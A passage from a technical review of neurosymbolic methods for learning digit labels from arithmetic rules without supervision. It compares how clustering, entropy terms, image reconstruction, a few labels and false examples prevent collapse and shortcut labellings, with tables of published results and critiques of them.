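$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\nabla_\Theta\log\sum_d e^{s_d(x)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\nabla_\Theta\log\sum_d e^{s_d(x)}\Big]$$

The first part raises the scores of real images, and the second lowers the scores of images drawn from the model. The two parts therefore cancel when the model's images resemble the real ones.

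Langevin sampling produces the model's images. It starts with an image $x_0$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the density, with some random noise $\varepsilon_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\nabla_x\log\sum_d e^{s_d(x_t)}+\sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

For the digits, Sansone and Manhaeve took 20 such steps per training update, with a step size $\alpha$ of 1 and noise $\sigma$ of 0.01. They started 95% of the chains from a store of 10,000 earlier samples and the rest from scratch. In theory, exact sampling requires a step size of $\sigma^2/2$, or 0.00005, so theirs was 20,000 times larger. Such settings are common for energy-based models because they make sampling fast, but the samples are only approximate. Even with this faster sampling, each update needs 20 extra forward and backward passes through the network.

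Sansone and Manhaeve derive the three terms as a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. The lowest possible values of the invariance and prior losses are therefore known in advance, so a collapse can be detected from the training curves. For a correct network on triplets, the invariance loss should approach 0 and the prior loss should approach 2.32 (slightly above 2.30, because small digits are more common). An all-zero network also has an invariance loss near 0, but its prior loss is far higher. A network could still have low values of both losses with the wrong clusters, for example if it merged 3 with 8 and split the 1s into upright and slanted ones.

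### Three failures and the terms that exclude them

*The Triad of Failure Modes and a Possible Way Out* (Sansone, 2023) proves a theorem about three ways clustering can fail, and the later GEDI paper restates it. In the first failure, the network computes the same features for every image. In the second, it puts every image in one cluster with certainty. In the third, swapping the predictions for different images does not change the loss, so the loss does not tie a cluster to any particular kind of image. For each failure and each term of the loss, the theorem establishes whether a network with that failure can still reach the term's best value.

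| Term | Same features for every image | One cluster for every image | Inconsistent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Excluded: every possible image would have the same density, unlike the real data | Allowed: one score can dominate the sum and still model the images perfectly | Allowed: exchanging predictions only reorders a sum over images |
| Invariance | Allowed: an image and its copy can both get the same certain label | Allowed: the two labels always agree | Excluded: an image's label would no longer match its copy's |
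| Prior | Allowed: the constant output can be 10% for each digit | Excluded: the average output is all on one cluster | Allowed: exchanging predictions leaves the average unchanged |

The all-zero labelling is the second failure, so only the prior term, GEDI's counterpart to infoloss, rules it out. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the other two terms to prevent total collapse on the triplets.

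The generative term may not be needed to prevent the first failure either. Sansone notes that, in theory, GEDI without this term allows constant features, but that this never happened in practice. He suggests that gradient descent may avoid the failure, but says this needs further analysis. A simpler explanation is that a network with constant features cannot satisfy the invariance and prior terms together, whereas the theorem covers each term separately. Such a network gives every image the same output, so the average output equals each individual output. The invariance term requires that output to be certain, but the prior term requires it to be even.

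If the prior is uniform, renaming the clusters consistently leaves all three terms unchanged. Only the rule can determine the names, so GEDI is no better than infoloss at selecting among the four permutations that satisfy addition modulo 10.

### Removing one term at a time

Sansone and Manhaeve tested the theorem on two artificial data sets of points in the plane. One forms two interlocking crescents ("moons") and the other a small ring inside a larger one ("circles"). The network had to separate the two shapes without labels. The altered copies were the same points with a little noise added. The table gives the NMI over five runs, with standard deviations.

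| Training objective | Moons | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.94 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Without the generative term | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.12 |
| Without the invariance term | 0.11 ± 0.15 | 0.22 ± 0.13 |
| Without the prior term | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Generative term only | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| SwAV | 0.76 ± 0.36 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.22 ± 0.10 | 0.13 ± 0.10 |

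The networks without a prior term put all points in one cluster, as the theorem allows. Without the invariance term, the clusters corresponded poorly to the shapes. SwAV failed differently on the circles. It used two clusters equally, but each contained half of each ring. Equal use of the clusters and agreement between nearby points are evidently not enough to find the right groups.

Removing the generative term had a much smaller effect. It lowered the score on the circles, where a model of the gap between the rings should help, and made no clear difference on the moons. On real images it made no measurable difference. The NMI was 0.25 with the term and 0.27 without it on the house numbers, 0.44 and 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and 0.87 in both cases on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). The CIFAR-100 figure is surprisingly high, given that a linear classifier trained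 with labels on the same network's features reached an accuracy of only 0.31. In Sansone's earlier paper, scores were slightly higher with the term on all three datasets, with the largest difference on the house numbers (0.25 with the term and 0.21 without it).

The generative term was more useful for recognising unfamiliar images. After training on house numbers, GEDI told them apart from CIFAR-10 photographs with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the generative term, the score was 0.10, so the network usually ranked the photographs as more familiar than the house numbers. The advantage depended on the data, and no method scored above 0.62 when the networks trained on CIFAR-10 instead.

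### Results on the triplets

Sansone and Manhaeve drew their triplets evenly from the 55 valid combinations and used no image twice. They measured accuracy and NMI on the ordinary MNIST test images. The rule alone led to total collapse in both versions, with an accuracy of 0.10 and an NMI of 0. The results with GEDI were:

| Version | Triplets | Accuracy without the rule | NMI without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | NMI with the rule |
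|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.41 ± 0.03 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.10 | 0.52 ± 0.26 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| 2023 | 10,000 | 0.17 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| 2025 | 100 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.01 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.01 |
| 2025 | 10,000 | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.10 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.00 |

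The 2023 figures are means over five runs and also appear in *GEDI*, the original paper of 2022. The 2025 figures are medians.

Without the rule, accuracy is close to the 0.10 expected from naming the clusters at random. The NMI is well above zero and rises with the amount of data, so the network learns something about the digits. But even with 30,000 images (10,000 triplets), the clusters are far from matching the digits.

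The rule evidently improves the clusters as well as naming them. With 10,000 triplets in the 2025 version, the NMI rises from 0.44 to 0.93, whereas naming finished clusters would raise the accuracy but leave the NMI unchanged. A triplet can correct the network's prediction for a single ambiguous image. If the network is confident that the first two digits are 3 and 5, the rule pushes its prediction for the third towards 8, even if the image looks more like a 3.

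In the 2023 result with 1,000 triplets, the NMI was 0.86 with little spread, so all five runs found good clusters. The accuracy was 0.52 with a spread of 0.26, so the runs must have differed greatly in how many clusters they named correctly. Wrong names cannot satisfy the rule on the full triplet data, but they can satisfy it on most of the data. For example, a network that only swaps the names 8 and 9 still satisfies the rule for 40 of the 55 combinations. Correcting that swap means changing the output for two whole clusters, while the clustering terms favour confident, stable assignments. This could explain the poor accuracy in some runs, but Sansone and Manhaeve do not report the confusion matrices that would confirm it.

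### What changed between the two versions

Almost everything about the experiment changed, so the increase from 0.52 to 0.96 with 1,000 triplets may not reflect progress in the clustering method.

| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | a separate output, trained first and then jointly | the ten class scores, trained jointly from the start |
| Clustering terms used with the rule | SwAV-style clustering plus a negative-free term | none, the rule loss replaces the invariance term |
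| Even use of the digits | Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm | entropy of the average output |
| Passes through the data (100; 1,000; 10,000 triplets) | 100; 30; 5 | 500; 100; 25 |
| Resulting training updates | 500; 1,500; 2,500 | 2,500; 5,000; 12,500 |

The update counts are calculated from the batch size of 60 images, or 20 triplets, in both versions. The 2023 counts include only the joint stage, because an equally long first stage trained the generative model alone. The later networks therefore trained with the rule for three to five times as long. With 1,000 triplets, longer training might account for much of the improvement, because it gives a network with good clusters and some wrong names more time to correct the names.

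Sansone and Manhaeve needed the separate first stage in 2023 because their method also used the generative model to make altered copies. It took a small random step away from an image and removed the part of the step that would change the density, leaving

$$\Delta_{\parallel}=\Delta-\frac{\nabla p\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}\,\nabla p$$

where $\Delta$ is the random step and $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the model's density near the image. After ten such steps, the copy has moved along the region where real images lie, and the clustering loss requires it to keep its label. On the circles, copies made in this way can travel around a ring without crossing the gap, and GEDI reached an NMI of 1.00 where SwAV scored 0. The procedure failed on the circles when the researchers skipped the first stage, since the model's density was then a poor guide. It also almost never helped when they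 asked for four or six clusters from two shapes, because it encourages each connected shape to be a single cluster.

The later version is simpler and needs only one stage of training. With 100 triplets, its accuracy was higher than the earlier version's (0.42 against 0.25), but its NMI was lower (0.35 against 0.41). With 10,000 triplets, both its scores were slightly lower.

### How much the entropy term explains

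In the 2025 experiment, the full method trained the network on the rule loss, the generative term and the entropy of the average output. Sansone and Manhaeve took the entropy term from DeepProbLog to replace their own prior term. They dropped the invariance term because they considered it redundant with the rule. The baseline network trained on the rule loss alone.

The table therefore compares a network protected against collapse with an unprotected one. Manhaeve and colleagues had found that the entropy term alone, given a large enough weight, consistently led to the correct solution on 16,000 triplets, so the result for 10,000 triplets might have been much the same without a generative model. No one has published results for 100 or 1,000 triplets using only the rule and the entropy term, so the generative term could be important there or make no difference.

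The comparison with the other column does not isolate a single term either, because the network without the rule had the invariance term and a different form and weight of the term for even use. The 2023 version kept its clustering terms alongside the rule, but it also has no run with the rule and an entropy term.

Replacing the invariance term with the rule makes sense in terms of the theorem. Like the invariance term, the rule loss allows constant features, since the network can output 0 with certainty for every image, and it allows a single cluster. It also excludes inconsistent labels, because exchanging predictions between images would break most of the sums. Sansone and Manhaeve support the replacement with training curves in which both losses fall, even though only the rule loss was minimised. This is weak evidence, because training on the rule alone leads to labelling every image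 0, which minimises both losses.

The published loss weights also appear to be swapped between the experiments with and without the rule. For the experiment with the rule, the appendix gives the generative term a weight of 1, the term for even use 400, and the invariance term and the rule loss 0. A network trained with these weights would have no information about which cluster is which digit and could not reach an accuracy of 0.97. For the experiment without the rule, the appendix gives the rule loss a weight of 25, which is most likely the weight used in the experiment with the rule.

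If so, the entropy term had 16 times the weight of the rule, compared with 8 times in DeepProbLog's successful runs. The difference in effect is probably larger, because DeepProbLog's term is scaled so that a total collapse raises it by 1, whereas entropy in natural logarithms changes by 2.30. If the rule loss has a weight of 1, a total collapse would then add about 37 to the weighted entropy term, while an undecided network could lower its rule loss by at most 2.90 by collapsing. The exact ratio depends on how the code averages the losses, but on this reading the entropy term alone would have been more than enough to prevent collapse.

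A proper test would train four versions with the same network, images and number of updates: the rule with only the entropy term, and that version with the generative term, the invariance term, or both added. The test would be most informative with 100 triplets, which contain only about 22 images of a 9 and 38 of a 0, because extra information from the images should matter most there.

Both versions also assume the user knows the number of classes and roughly how common each one is. Sansone and Manhaeve describe this as a limitation when classes are unknown or very rare.

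### Clustering before the rule is used

A different approach is to finish the clustering first and apply the rule only to the clusters. Agarwal, Sreepathy and Mouatadid (2023), in *A Scalable Technique for Weak-Supervised Learning with Domain Constraints*, did this for a sum-label task in which images form numbers of up to ten digits, and each example gives the sum of two to six such numbers. Their method has four steps:

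1. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore images, reduces each image to ten numbers. The standard k-means algorithm then groups the images into ten clusters.
2. An integer program looks for the digit that each cluster stands for. Every example gives one linear equation in the ten unknown digits, and the program minimises the total error over a batch of 100 examples. The method keeps the answer from the batch whose solution fits the most examples overall.
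3. The known sums correct individual images. The method first trusts images close to the centre of their cluster. If all but one of the images in an example are trusted, the sum determines the last one, whatever its cluster.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels.

In the first step, 91.3% of the images shared the majority digit of their cluster. This corresponds to an NMI of at least about 0.79, well above the 0.44 to 0.68 that GEDI reached without the rule on half as many images, so good clusters on MNIST don't require an elaborate objective. The final classifier was 92% to 97% accurate, with the best results for short numbers, where the third step can correct more images. With two five-digit numbers per example, using each image about three times instead of once raised the accuracy from 93% to 98%.

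The main advantage of Agarwal and colleagues' method is speed. Its integer program has ten unknowns however long the numbers are, while the number of combinations that DeepProbLog must consider multiplies with every added image. Training took about the same time for all the number lengths, excluding the autoencoder, which was trained once in about 30 minutes. The method was somewhat less accurate, however, predicting 95% of the sums of two single digits correctly, compared with 97.2% for DeepProbLog with the same number of pairs.

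This method avoids collapse while training the classifier because that stage does not use the rule loss. Collapse is still possible on the triplet task, where the sum is another image. There the integer program would minimise the total of $|v_a+v_b-v_c|$, where each $v$ is the digit assigned to a cluster, and assigning 0 to all ten clusters makes that total exactly zero. With imperfect clusters, the correct assignment would leave some error, so the program would choose the collapsed one. This is easy to prevent in an integer program by requiring the ten digits to be different. If the clusters are good enough, the correct assignment should then have the smallest error.

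A milder form of the same approach is to pre-train only the features and then train the whole network on the rule. This should help somewhat, because a network with good features could use the early signal from images of large digits before the biases overwhelm it. But pre-training changes only the starting point, not the objective, so it would be safer to keep an entropy term as well.

If clustering in advance mixes 4s and 9s, no choice of cluster names can separate them, and the model must rely on later corrections such as those in the third step. Joint training in GEDI lets the rule change the clusters while they form. This makes it more attractive when the symbols do not correspond to obvious visual groups, but clustering first is faster and easier to check when the symbols are clearly distinct and the rules are long.

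## Adding image reconstruction

Clustering keeps digits apart by comparing images with one another. Reconstruction aims at the same result by requiring that the network's output be informative enough to redraw the image. A second network, the decoder, turns the reported digit back into a picture, and the loss grows with the difference between that picture and the original. If the classifier reports 0 for every image, the decoder always receives the same input and can only produce one picture. (GEDI's generative term has no decoder, and it allows every image to be in one cluster.)

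In its simplest form, the combined loss for a triplet is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log R+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathcal{R}(x_i),\qquad \mathcal{R}(x)=-\sum_{d=0}^{9}p(d\mid x)\,\log p_\psi(x\mid d)$$

where $p_\psi(x\mid d)$ is the probability that the decoder, with weights $\psi$, assigns to image $x$ when it receives digit $d$. If the decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian noise, the negative logarithm is, up to constants, the squared difference between the drawing and the image.

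### A nine-pixel example

Suppose that 0 and 1 are the only digits and that every image has three rows of three pixels. A 0 is a ring of eight black pixels around a white centre, and a 1 is a black middle column, so the two images differ in seven pixels. If the classifier labels both digits correctly, the decoder can learn one drawing per label and reproduce every image without error. If the classifier labels both as 0, the decoder has to use one drawing for both, and the error is lowest when that drawing is their average. The three valid triplets contain five 0s and four 1s, so those seven pixels come out mid-grey and each adds about 0.25 to the squared error. The total error is about 1.7 per image and 5.2 per triplet. Both classifiers have a rule loss of zero, so the correct one has the lower total loss for any positive weight on the reconstruction loss.

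This does not mean that training will find it. An undecided classifier, which gives each digit a probability of one half on every image, also has a reconstruction error of 5.2, because its labels say nothing about the image either. Moving from undecided to all-zero lowers the rule loss from 0.98 to 0 and leaves the reconstruction error where it was. An entropy term penalises that move from the start, but reconstruction can only help if the classifier begins to separate the images before the biases shift. Its gradient on the score of digit $d$ is

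$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial s_d}=p(d\mid x)\,(\ell_d-\bar\ell)$$

where $\ell_d$ is the error of the drawing for $d$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average error under the classifier's output. The gradient is zero while all the drawings are alike, and it fades again for any digit whose probability approaches zero. So reconstruction makes the all-zero labelling a worse solution without closing the easy route to it. This is an argument from the formula, and no cited experiment has tested it.

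### What perfect reconstruction rules out

Real handwriting varies in slant and thickness, which a label can't convey. With only ten drawings available, a decoder might do better by using two of them for upright and slanted 1s and a single one for 4s and 9s. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues therefore add a style code $z$, a list of numbers that the network also computes from the image, and give the decoder both:

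$$\mathcal{R}(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{(c,z)\sim p(c,z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\psi(x\mid c,z)\big]$$

The theorem about this loss rests on two assumptions. The first is that each combination of digits and style produces exactly one image, and no two combinations produce the same image. The second is that the label depends only on the digit, the style code depends only on the style, and the decoder recovers the digit from the label and the style from the style code. The loss then splits into a part for digits and a part for style. The digit part reaches zero only if the decoder can tell the true digit from the label with certainty, which is impossible when two digits share a label. The labellings that minimise the loss are therefore exactly those that give different digits different labels.

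With a classifier that reads one image at a time, adding reconstruction leaves only the correct labelling on the triplets. On addition modulo 10, it removes the six labellings that merge digits, but the four permutations remain. With $k=3$, for example, the classifier reports every 1 as a 3 and every 3 as a 9, and the decoder learns to draw a 1 when it receives the label 3 and a 3 when it receives 9. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* traces such shortcuts to symmetry in the rule and notes that modular arithmetic has them even when the constraints connect all the symbols.

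A network that reads all the images together can learn far more maps, and many remain possible even with reconstruction. If $n$ combinations share a label, the network can map them to one another in $n^n$ ways, of which $n!$ keep them distinct. Reconstruction reduces the count from $55^{55}$ to $55!$ for the triplets, which is still about $10^{73}$, and from 65,536 to 576 for the parity of three bits. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained a small encoder and decoder on the parity task, with the bits themselves as input and no style code. The model they show predicted the parity and reconstructed its input but output the wrong bits. This is unsurprising, since 575 of the 576 remaining maps are wrong.

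### Leakage through the style code

The second assumption is more likely to fail because nothing in the loss enforces it. The network computes the style code from the whole image, so the code can also contain the digit. In the nine-pixel example, the network could classify every image as 0 and set one style number to 0 for a ring and 1 for a column. The decoder would reconstruct both images perfectly, and the total loss would be zero despite the collapse.

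A larger weight on reconstruction does not help, since a leaked digit gives a low error at any weight. Removing the style code stops the leak but again limits the model to ten drawings. Shortening the code is not guaranteed to stop the leak, because a single real number can distinguish ten digits if it is precise enough.

Variational autoencoders limit the code's precision by adding noise to it and penalising the information it carries. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the code's distribution for an image and a fixed prior, usually a standard normal distribution. On average, it is at least as large as the information, in nats, that the code carries about the image. A code that identifies one of ten equally common digits therefore has an average penalty of at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If the label is exempt from the penalty and the penalty has enough weight, storing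 the digit in the label gives a lower loss than storing it in the style code. Too much weight would also keep the style code from storing slant and thickness, as it is meant to.

None of the experiments cited here compares different sizes of style code or measures how much information about the digit a style code contains. A simple check would be to redraw an image using another image's style code. If the drawn digit changes, the style code contains information about the digit.

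### VAEL

The best-developed system of this type is the one that Misino, Marra and Sansone, in *VAEL* (2022), built by joining a variational autoencoder to ProbLog. Each of their digit images shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the only label is the sum. The model processes an image in four steps:

1. An encoder computes a style code $z$ of 8 numbers and a symbolic code $z_{\text{sym}}$ of 15.
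2. A small network turns the symbolic code into 20 probabilities, ten for each digit.
3. ProbLog computes the probability of the sum $y$ from these, and also draws one definite pair of digits, $\omega$, at random.
4. The decoder redraws the image from $z$ and $\omega$.

A random draw normally blocks the gradient, so the model uses the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise to the log probabilities of the 100 pairs and takes a softmax of the result. Training maximises

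$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,\omega)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid z_{\text{sym}})\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,z_{\text{sym}}\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(z,z_{\text{sym}})\big)$$

The decoder receives the pair of digits instead of the symbolic code itself, so no style can pass through that channel. The style code can still carry the digits, though. According to the preprint of *VAEL* (2022), the best weights were 0.1 for reconstruction, 1 for the sum and 0.00001 for the divergence, which was the smallest divergence weight tried. At that weight, hiding a digit in the style code adds only about 0.00002 to the loss. The divergence also penalises the symbolic code, so it discourages storing the digit twice but doesn't favour one code over the other. In VAEL, the sum label forces the digits into the symbolic code, but the triplet task has no such label.

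VAEL predicted 84.8% of test sums correctly on a data set of 64,400 images, 65% of which were used for training. CCVAE, a variational autoencoder that ties its code directly to the sum and does not represent individual digits, predicted 52.8% correctly. With only ten training images per pair of digits, VAEL still predicted 44.5% correctly, while CCVAE predicted 12.1% with a hundred per pair. Misino and colleagues also had each model generate images together with their sums, and checked the digits with a separate classifier. The digits matched the sum in 79.2% of VAEL's images and 51.4% of CCVAE's.

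These results support adding logic to an autoencoder, but they do not measure what the decoder contributes, because CCVAE also reconstructs its input and the comparison has no version of VAEL without the decoder. Such a version would essentially be DeepProbLog, whose 97.2% on sums comes from an easier set-up with one digit per image. VAEL's encoder processes both digits at once, so it can swap them, reading 3 and 2 as 2 and 3, without changing the sum or worsening the reconstruction. The researchers fixed this with digit labels for 100 images, one per ordered pair, before testing subtraction and powers, where order matters.

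### Digit sums with and without reconstruction

Marconato and colleagues tested this directly in their 2023 paper, using MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with 16 digit pairs. The classifier processed each digit separately, and the decoder reconstructed both images from 40 numbers, 20 from the outputs for the two digits and 20 for style. The table gives F1 scores on the digits without and with reconstruction, out of 100 and averaged over ten runs.

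| Other added terms | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 53.9 → 38.1 |
| Labels for 4s and 9s | 0.1 → 1.9 | 21.5 → 61.5 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 → 96.2 | 41.5 → 47.2 | 98.6 → 98.5 |

Reconstruction alone did not improve digit accuracy. This doesn't by itself contradict the theorem, because a network could keep every digit distinct and still score zero by learning the task's one wrong permutation, which mislabels all ten digits. But the confusion matrices show that different digits still received the same label. With both reconstruction and entropy, DeepProbLog used only three digit labels. A network can get every training sum right this way, by reading 0 and 5 as 2, reading 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4, and reading 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6. A decoder given only the label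 6 would then have to draw four different digits. Either the style code supplied the difference or training never came close to the minimum that the theorem describes. The published scores are not enough to tell which.

Reconstruction also lowered the score on the sums in two of the three systems, from 85.1 to 79.8 for DeepProbLog and from 98.1 to 76.3 for Logic Tensor Networks. With the semantic loss, the score stayed above 99, probably because that model predicts the sum with a separate neural layer. The researchers tried six weights, from 0.1 to 10, and chose among them first by the score on the sums, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to have caused the drops. For the combined terms, they kept the ratio of the individual weights fixed and varied only the overall strength, which makes a poor balance between the terms more likely.

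Reconstruction helped most clearly when labels were also used, both with the semantic loss and with DeepProbLog. This makes sense if the labels rule out the wrong permutation and reconstruction helps the network tell the unlabelled digits apart.

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues is more favourable, with a summary table that lists reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on the digit-sum tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the scores above or with the overview's own text, which describes a wrong labelling of four digits that satisfies the rule and doesn't hinder reconstruction. The most encouraging result for a task without labels is still MultiplexNet's, from a model that also learned to generate the images.

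### Cost compared with an entropy term

Unlike an entropy term, which adds no weights to the network, image reconstruction requires a decoder. Based on the layer sizes in *VAEL*, the decoder has about 800,000 weights, more than the encoder. Training for 100 passes through the data took about an hour and a quarter on one GeForce 2080 Ti graphics card, which is manageable, but there are also more settings to tune. The values *VAEL* lists for the digit task make 504 combinations, with five runs for each.

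Neither term needs labels, but reconstruction has two advantages. It makes no assumption about how common each digit is, and it works even with two triplets per step because it scores each image separately. No one has published a comparison of how many images each term needs on the triplets.

Reconstruction is harder with complicated images. Misino and colleagues' second data set contained pictures of a video-game character moving on a small grid, labelled with the direction of the move. CCVAE predicted every move correctly but drew only the background, leaving out the character because so few pixels depended on it. A pedestrian in a street scene is a similar case. The 2026 overview describes reconstruction as impractical for images like these without extra information such as object outlines. It lists reconstruction as untested on the driving task BDD-OIA, where the entropy term brought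 a modest improvement. It suggests contrastive learning as an alternative that is much easier to optimise, but lists no tests of it on these tasks either.

Training with a decoder can also include the entropy term. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) tests some models with a reconstruction penalty, and its experiments add a small entropy term because it helped models fit the data when few or no symbols had labels. On the triplets, the entropy term would oppose the early drift towards 0 while the decoder is still learning to reconstruct images.

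## Adding labels, false examples, prototypes or a second task

For addition modulo 10, adding either an entropy term or image reconstruction still leaves four possible labellings that keep all ten digits distinct. Only one is correct, and if the digits are equally common, nothing in the images or the rule shows which. That information has to come from elsewhere, most directly from a person who labels a few images.

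### Labels for a few images

The standard method adds a cross-entropy term for $m$ labelled images, where image $x_j$ shows digit $d_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log R\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(d_j\mid x_j)$$

If the network treats equal digits alike, one label can be enough to prevent collapse. On the ordinary triplets, labelling any digit except 0 rules out the all-zero solution. On addition modulo 10, each solution multiplies every digit by some $k$, so the label's effect depends on the digit. Labelling a 1, 3, 7 or 9 leaves only the correct solution, $k=1$. Labelling a 2, 4, 6 or 8 also allows $k=6$, labelling a 5 allows every odd $k$, and labelling a 0 excludes nothing.

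Labels may still fail to prevent a collapse. If there are ten labelled images, one of each digit, and the network gives the same output for every image, the label term equals the cross-entropy to a uniform prior and pushes the biases away from 0 as strongly as that prior would. But the network can memorise the ten images. The label term then falls to almost zero and no longer opposes a collapse on the thousands of other images. An entropy term covers every image in the batch, which may be why labels and entropy together worked so much better than either alone for DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd.

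*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) uses a few fully labelled examples when training networks on a sequence of tasks. In one illustration, the network must decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task shows only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. The network needs only two colour names to get every answer right, so it can merge the four colours into two. The method adds cross-entropy on the labelled examples to prevent such mergers, and trains the network to keep its earlier symbol predictions when the task changes.

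### The semantic loss as a supplement to labels

The semantic loss began as an addition to labelled training. In the classification experiments by Xu and colleagues, the rule concerned one image at a time and required exactly one of the ten outputs to be true. They computed its probability as if the outputs were independent yes-or-no variables:

$$P(\text{exactly one})=\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j)$$

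A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% satisfies the rule with probability 0.39, which gives a loss of 0.95. If it becomes certain of any one digit, the loss falls to zero. The rule therefore rewards the network for making a definite choice, whether or not the choice is right. A network that classifies every image as the same digit, such as 0 or 7, satisfies the rule perfectly, and only the labels penalize it for doing so.

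Combining the semantic loss with a few labels worked well. The labels roughly separated the classes, and the semantic loss then made the network predict confidently on the unlabelled images, which improved the boundaries between classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Labelled images | Labels only | Labels and semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 |
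| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 500 | 78.1 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 |

When all the training examples were labeled, the semantic loss made almost no difference. On MNIST with 100 labels, training with a penalty on the entropy of each prediction, which, like the semantic loss, rewards confidence, gave 96.3% accuracy. Self-training, in which the network uses its own confident predictions as labels, gave 72.6%, less than training on the labels alone.

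These results are now dated. They were close to the best of their time on MNIST, where the ladder network reached 98.9% with 100 labels, but Xu and colleagues noted that another method had already beaten their CIFAR-10 result by five percentage points. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from a single run. The label counts exclude another 10,000 images that Xu and colleagues set aside for validation.

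### How many labels the coin experiment needed

In the coin experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues, the only label is whether two coins show the same side, and four solutions fit it equally well. The researchers also added examples that gave heads or tails for one of the coins. The table shows how many of 100 runs had each outcome.

| Extra labelled examples | Runs with the intended solution | Runs with one of the other three | Runs with none |
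|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 33 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| 10 | 92 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The labels selected among the four solutions and also made the task easier to learn, reducing the share of runs that found no solution from 56% to 4%.

If the labels always describe the first coin, two labelled examples are enough in principle to rule out all three wrong solutions, provided the coins match in one example and differ in the other. If the networks have exchanged heads and tails, any label contradicts them. If they have exchanged the coins, a label contradicts them only when the coins differ, and if they have made both exchanges, only when the coins match. With fair coins, five random examples include both a matching and a differing pair about 94% of the time. Yet with five labels, 21 of the 61 runs that found a solution found a wrong one.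 In most of those runs, the labels must have been sufficient to rule out the wrong solution, but perhaps the networks fitted the few labelled images as exceptions.

### False examples

Another kind of outside information is a triplet that breaks the rule, such as 3, 5 and 7, marked as false. The loss for a false example is $-\log(1-R)$, where $R$ is the rule probability, so training pushes $R$ down. An all-zero network gives this triplet the same high $R$ as any other. Its loss on the false triplet is 3.5 if it assigns 99% to 0 on every image, and 8.1 if it assigns 99.99%. A false example therefore excludes the all-zero labelling without identifying any of the digits.

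However, a few false examples may not stop the drift towards 0 at the start of training. A network that gives the same output for every image assigns the same rule probability to every triplet, and its loss is lowest when that probability equals the share of true triplets in the data. If half the triplets are true, the best rule probability is 0.5. The network can reach it by giving the digit 0 a probability of about 79% on every image and dividing the rest equally among the other digits. This reduces its average loss from 1.48 to 0.69, but 0 is still the most probable digit on every image.

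The drift disappears if about 5.5% of the triplets are true, the proportion expected if all three digits were random. A network that gives every digit equal probability already has a rule probability of 0.055, so the average gradient on the biases is zero and the network can improve only by telling images apart. Reaching this proportion takes about 17 false triplets for every true one, or fewer if the false triplets are given a correspondingly larger weight. No cited experiment has tested these proportions on the triplets. The closest test is the traffic-light experiment by Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, in which adding violations was enough for separate networks to learn all four combinations.

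Shuffling the third images among the triplets can be an easy way to make false examples, but about 13% of the shuffled triplets still form correct sums by chance. Marking every shuffled triplet as false would penalise a correct network on that 13%, so someone would have to check the triplets or allow for the error rate in the loss.

In addition modulo 10, whether a labelling makes a false triplet look true depends on how far the third digit is from the correct one. For a false triplet $(a,b,c)$, let $e$ be the difference $c-a-b$, modulo 10. A labelling that multiplies every digit by $k$ changes this difference to $ke$, so the triplet looks true exactly when $ke$ is a multiple of 10.

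| False triplet | Difference $e$ | Labellings it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 9 | $k=0$ |
| 3, 5, 6 | 8 | $k=0$ and $k=5$ |
| 3, 5, 3 | 5 | $k=0, 2, 4, 6$ and $8$ |

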